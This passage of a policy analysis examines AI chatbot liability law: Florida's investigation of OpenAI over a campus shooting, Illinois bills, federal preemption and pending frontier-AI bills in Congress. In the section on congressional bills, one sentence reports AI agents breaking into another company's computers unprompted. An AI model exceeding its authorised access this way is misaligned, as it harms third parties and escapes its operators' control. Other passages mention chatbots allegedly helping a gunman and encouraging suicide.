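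This is less certain because the bill defines a "user" as "any natural person, regardless of age", without requiring that the person has used the chatbot. A victim's lawyer could argue that this covers everyone. A court would probably find that "user" keeps some of its normal meaning, especially because the injury must come "through the use of" the chatbot. The newspaper's description may be based on the broad reading, or on something Gong-Gershowitz said about her plans for the bill.

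The Florida case can't be the source of the Illinois bill's original wording. Gong-Gershowitz filed the bill on 4 February, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026), and based it on EPIC's model bill.

Her published reasons don't suggest that the Florida case influenced her either. She told the Chicago Sun-Times that a person might refer someone with signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis to a professional, while chatbots tend to validate whatever the user says. In a statement published by the Illinois House Democrats after the 4 May hearing, she compared chatbots with other dangerous products and said the bill would close "a loophole that Big Tech has been counting on". Ten days later she told Moore that AI laws should address "the real harms that we're seeing in the world". The shooting could be one of those harms, but she didn't mention it.

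In its written testimony against HB 5044 on 1 May, the technology trade association NetChoice (2026) didn't mention Florida's investigation either. It asked whether a provider would be liable if a user misused its chatbot, which is almost the same question the investigation raises. The evidence that the Florida case influenced the bill is therefore weak, consisting only of one newspaper's paraphrase and its date.

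### OpenAI's change of position

The investigation more plausibly influenced OpenAI than it did Illinois legislators. Prosecutors suspect the company of sharing responsibility for two deaths, so it has an obvious reason not to be seen asking for protection from lawsuits arising from a hundred deaths. It would also have a reason not to state that motive, because prosecutors could quote the statement. OpenAI's explanation, that it had never meant to endorse the shield, doesn't mention Florida, but the company would probably have left Florida out whether or not the investigation had influenced it.

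Other reasons would explain OpenAI's reversal even if Uthmeier had never opened an investigation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time" (Transformer, quoted by Miller). The sponsor no longer expected the shield to survive, so OpenAI lost very little by disowning it. SB 315 still offered the uniform rules OpenAI wanted.

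Internal messages from April and May could show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed Florida when they decided to abandon the shield. Unless such messages become public, a link between the Florida case and that decision is plausible but unproven.

### Journalists who connected the stories

News coverage created some of the impression that one dispute drove the other. Tangermann opened *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* with Uthmeier's 9 April announcement, then turned to SB 3444, writing that OpenAI was "actively seeking to absolve itself of legal responsibility" while facing lawsuits over suicides and murder.

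The comparison is fair, since both stories were about whether OpenAI should be held responsible for harm involving its chatbot. But Tangermann quoted no legislator who connected them, and OpenAI had testified for a bill that was already two months old. The shooting also had far too few victims for the shield to have protected OpenAI in the Florida case, though the comparison could lead readers to think otherwise.

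Articles like this might have influenced lawmakers by making the liability shield look worse. Showing that they did would require a legislator's statement, or perhaps letters from constituents that mentioned Florida, and the published accounts of the Illinois debate contain neither.

### Florida

The best-supported link is between the investigation and Uthmeier's own proposal in September. He was responsible for both, and he had already admitted doubts about whether existing law covered OpenAI.

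Even so, the shooting was only one of Uthmeier's reasons for the proposal. He also cited chatbots that had encouraged users to kill themselves, and he wanted to hold chatbots liable for giving medical advice, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*. The head of the state's law enforcement department, who joined him at the announcement, spoke about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Uthmeier also complained that technology companies had enjoyed a "hall pass" for 15 years while their addictive features harmed children, according to WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026). He might have proposed an AI law without the shooting, though probably not one so concerned with chatbots that help criminals.

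Florida's legislature considered much the same AI bill before and after Uthmeier's announcements, which allows a rough comparison. The first version, SB 482, was Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" and included restrictions on companion chatbots. It passed the state Senate 35 to 2 but died in the House without a reading, according to The Alligator. That was in March, before either inquiry. The Alligator links the campaign for regulation to Sewell Setzer III, whose suicide led to the *Garcia* lawsuit.

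DeSantis tried again by adding AI to a special session on congressional districts, which opened on 28 April, a week after the criminal investigation began. The Senate passed the refiled bill 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the House again refused to consider it. The Senate's tally differed from its earlier vote by only two votes, which could just reflect attendance.

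House Speaker Daniel Perez said the House wouldn't take up the issue because no one had filed a bill on it before the session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). DeSantis pointed out that no House member had filed one in the two weeks since he had put AI on the agenda (WGCU, 2026). Perez and the governor already disagreed on much else, and the Trump administration had contacted Perez about the original bill, according to News From The States. Any effect the investigation had on House members didn't overcome those obstacles.

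The comparison is limited because a week is a short time to change minds, and because the bill was about protecting consumers, so a legislator appalled by the shooting might not have seen it as the remedy. Its supporters don't seem to have presented it as one either. According to the Miami Herald (2026), a video promoting the bill warned of "Chatbots coaching kids to suicide" and of AI that sexually exploited children, but the published excerpts don't mention Florida State.

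### Other states and the June inquiry

Since 2025, lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). The article begins with Florida's lawsuit, but its main explanation for the bills is also children's deaths, and it credits lawsuits over those deaths with helping to start the wave.

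Comments from the two state legislators they interviewed fit that account. Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's law on companion chatbots, mentioned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him to end his life. Lisa Callan, who sponsored a similar bill in Washington, said that "lives are being lost" and that her state couldn't wait for Congress. Neither is quoted on the Florida shooting. California's law took effect in January 2026, so the investigation could not have prompted it.

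Other attorneys general may have paid closer attention to the case than lawmakers did. In mid-June, less than two weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed that a coalition of attorneys general was investigating it. The coalition had requested information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the coalition's concerns seriously, but did not say what they were.

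Attorneys general often share information and copy one another's cases, so Florida could well have encouraged the coalition. But they were interested in AI companies before Uthmeier's inquiry. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to OpenAI and other companies, warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harming children. A statement from a coalition member, or a request for records about the Florida State shooting, would be much better evidence of a connection than the dates. But it would only be evidence of influence on enforcement, because the coalition was investigating a company and had not proposed a law.

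## Whether states or Congress should set the rules

Florida and Illinois are making rules for AI models that developers sell in every state. Congress could preempt many of those rules, meaning that federal law would override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

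### The case for one federal rule

Because developers sell the same models nationwide, one state's rule can affect users in every other state. Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI is an extreme example, because a judge in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 residents, could stop the company from developing models for users in all 50 states. Strict liability in one large state could also lead developers to change their models nationwide.

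Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argue that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines." DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026) takes the quote from an article supporting their Great American AI Act, which they released in draft on 4 June 2026.

Differing state laws may burden small companies the most. Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would burden startups, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). The American Innovators Network made the same argument against HB 5044 in Illinois, The Center Square reports. If adapting a chatbot to each state's law cost $20,000, complying in 20 states would cost $400,000, a fifth of the revenue of a startup that takes in $2 million a year. The argument is much weaker against SB 315, whose costliest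 duties apply only to large developers.

Congress could also set technical standards that states would struggle to write. Federal agencies could supply the national auditing standards that TechNet found missing in Illinois, and they have classified knowledge of weapons that a state emergency agency lacks. But Congress could do this without preempting state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must also replace state rules, because otherwise developers would have one more set of rules to follow.

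### The case for the states

Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier developers. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, but its commitments are voluntary. If Congress had blocked state AI laws in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits, and no federal law would have required them.

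States also have long experience with the subject, since their courts developed most of American injury law and their prosecutors handle most murders. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, relies on this tradition in a model state bill that would treat frontier models as products. The bill places harm from AI within a state's "traditional police powers", its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Congress could still set the rules itself, because it can regulate products sold across state lines.

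The Constitution also does not generally forbid a state to adopt a rule that changes products elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Carmakers have sold cars under differing state injury laws for decades. That weakens the claim that AI developers need a single liability rule, though carmakers can use past accidents to estimate their losses much better than AI developers can.

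States can reduce the differences between their laws themselves by copying one another. MultiState reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Once enough large states pass matching laws, developers follow the same rules everywhere. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have already created a de facto national standard this way.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on frontier models, centered on published safety frameworks. Congress could use the state laws as a blueprint and see which requirements work before applying them to the whole country.

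Reverse federalism has two weaknesses as a substitute for a federal law. Any state can depart from the common text, as Illinois did by adding audits. The matching laws also cover disclosure, while the rules on who pays for an injury still vary by state. Even if a developer complied with all three laws, Florida could use a different test from other states to decide whether its chatbot was defective.

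### What Trump's order can and cannot do

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so SB 315 will take effect in January 2027 unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or Illinois changes it. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations only if Congress has given them the power. Trump's order also urged Congress to regulate AI, which reflects the limits of what he could do alone.

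According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and restricted some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that don't comply with his policy. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, because a conflict with Trump's policy is not enough. A state can give up the money or sue on the grounds that Congress never attached that condition to it.

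Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* notes that the order's exceptions include laws that protect children and laws on state governments' own use of AI. But these exceptions limit the legislation that Trump told his advisers to draft, not the lawsuits that the task force can bring.

The Justice Department's best-known case under this policy is against Colorado. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department asked to join the suit two weeks later, and the court agreed. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only state AI law Trump's order singled out.

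A court order soon gave companies temporary relief from the Colorado requirements due to begin on 30 June, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). On 2 May state legislators introduced a bill to drop mandatory bias audits and delay the law until January 2027. This was their third attempt to rewrite the law, so they had doubts about it before the federal government joined the case. Still, a lawsuit can pressure legislators before a judge rules on whether their law is constitutional.

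The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Illinois or Florida over AI by early December 2026, and its argument against Colorado would be of little use against either. The department argued that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it "compels discrimination", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. SB 315 has nothing to do with discrimination. xAI's separate challenge to a California law on disclosing training data is a better guide, since SB 315 also requires disclosure. The trial court refused to block the California law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

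Florida's criminal investigation is an even less likely target, because prosecutors are using an accomplice statute that applies to everyone. Federal pressure on Florida has been political, such as the Trump administration's opposition to Governor DeSantis's AI bill. Illinois passed SB 315 despite Trump's order, and *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) lists Illinois among several states that were increasingly regulating AI.

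### The federal standard Illinois would accept

To avoid duplicate rules, SB 315 lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent, as the California and New York laws do. Illinois also requires that the federal standard include outside audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 3444 would have accepted a developer's agreement with a federal agency without requiring audits.

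If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, but did not require audits, developers could not use that federal law to satisfy SB 315 and would still have to hire auditors from 2028. If Congress also preempted state rules on frontier models, the audit requirement would no longer apply, because an Illinois statute cannot bind Congress. The clause therefore gives developers a reason to support federal audits only while SB 315 remains in force.

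*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. That could make SB 315's audits easier to carry out, since the companies would already have auditors. But it would not necessarily satisfy the Illinois condition, which depends on how rigorous the federal audits are and whether the deadline counts as a federal standard.

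### The bills in Congress

Federal proposals became less restrictive of state law during 2026. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have preempted California's law on training data, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter".

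Safety advocates objected too. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws.

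Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. By December Trahan had released a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. It was one of three major bills on frontier AI, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

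The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the hacked company could seek compensation from the developer. If the final text doesn't require proof of carelessness, the rule would resemble Rhode Island's S 358.

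That rule would probably not help the families of the Florida State victims. ChatGPT answered the gunman's questions, but he carried out the attack himself. The families in the hypothetical gas attacks would have the same difficulty, because the attacker used the model's advice to do what he intended. They could argue that the developer never intended its model to help make a weapon, but they would still have to show that giving advice counts as an action against the passengers.

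Other proposals deal with liability more directly. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on product liability for AI, would override state law only where the two conflict, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Under the bill, a court would dismiss a startup that built an app on a large developer's model if the developer is in court and solvent and the startup is not otherwise liable. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

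Some senators have combined new duties for developers with preemption of state law. A draft under negotiation in September included a duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March would also impose a duty of care. It would preempt certain state rules but let states give people greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

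Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. Trump could still veto them. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law quickly, the states would remain in charge for some time, because most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, those provisions would begin in September 2028, eight months after the Illinois audits.

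### Which state laws would survive

The effect on state law would depend on how Congress worded the preemption clause. The table compares three approaches as if the bills mentioned had become state law.

| State measure | Congress preempts only rules on developing models | Congress bans most AI-specific state rules | Congress sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 and similar laws | Largely displaced | Displaced | Stricter rules survive |
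| HB 5044, on chatbot liability | Probably survives | Probably displaced | Survives if it gives victims at least as much protection |
| Uthmeier's proposed criminal law | Uncertain, since it would cover design and training | Displaced unless Congress exempts criminal law | Probably survives |
| Florida's principals statute and ordinary negligence law | Survive | Probably survive | Survive |

A federal minimum could still override a state liability shield. If Congress gave people a right to compensation when a model attacked them, a state could not take that right away with a law like SB 3444.

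Congress can protect general state law by naming it in a statute. A model federal statute by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, would set uniform rules for developers while preserving state consumer protection, criminal law and common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* warned that the wording of the 2025 moratorium would block lawsuits by people whom AI systems had injured. The House version made an exception for generally applicable laws, so it probably would not have blocked ordinary negligence claims, but it might have blocked a state statute written specifically for chatbot injuries.

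Congress can block even ordinary injury claims by wording a law badly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Federal regulators had approved the device, and Congress had barred states from imposing different "requirements" on such devices. The Supreme Court held that the word covered duties under negligence and product liability law, so the patient's main claims failed. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her award against a drug company, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. Congress had not written a similar clause for prescription drugs.

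The difference would matter under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Suppose the regulator approved the model used in the gas attacks after the developer had tested its safeguards only in English. If the law had a clause like the one for medical devices, the developer could argue that a jury could not require tests in other languages. If Congress instead preserved stronger state law, the families could argue that approval was only a minimum requirement.

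But a clause preserving injury lawsuits doesn't save every claim. The federal car safety law had such a clause, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices. If a federal AI regulator let developers choose among safeguards, victims' claims could fail for the same reason.

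Congress is less likely to override a state's general criminal laws unintentionally. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, even though federal law already regulated their employment. Congress could expressly forbid states to prosecute AI companies, but none of the three main frontier bills does so.
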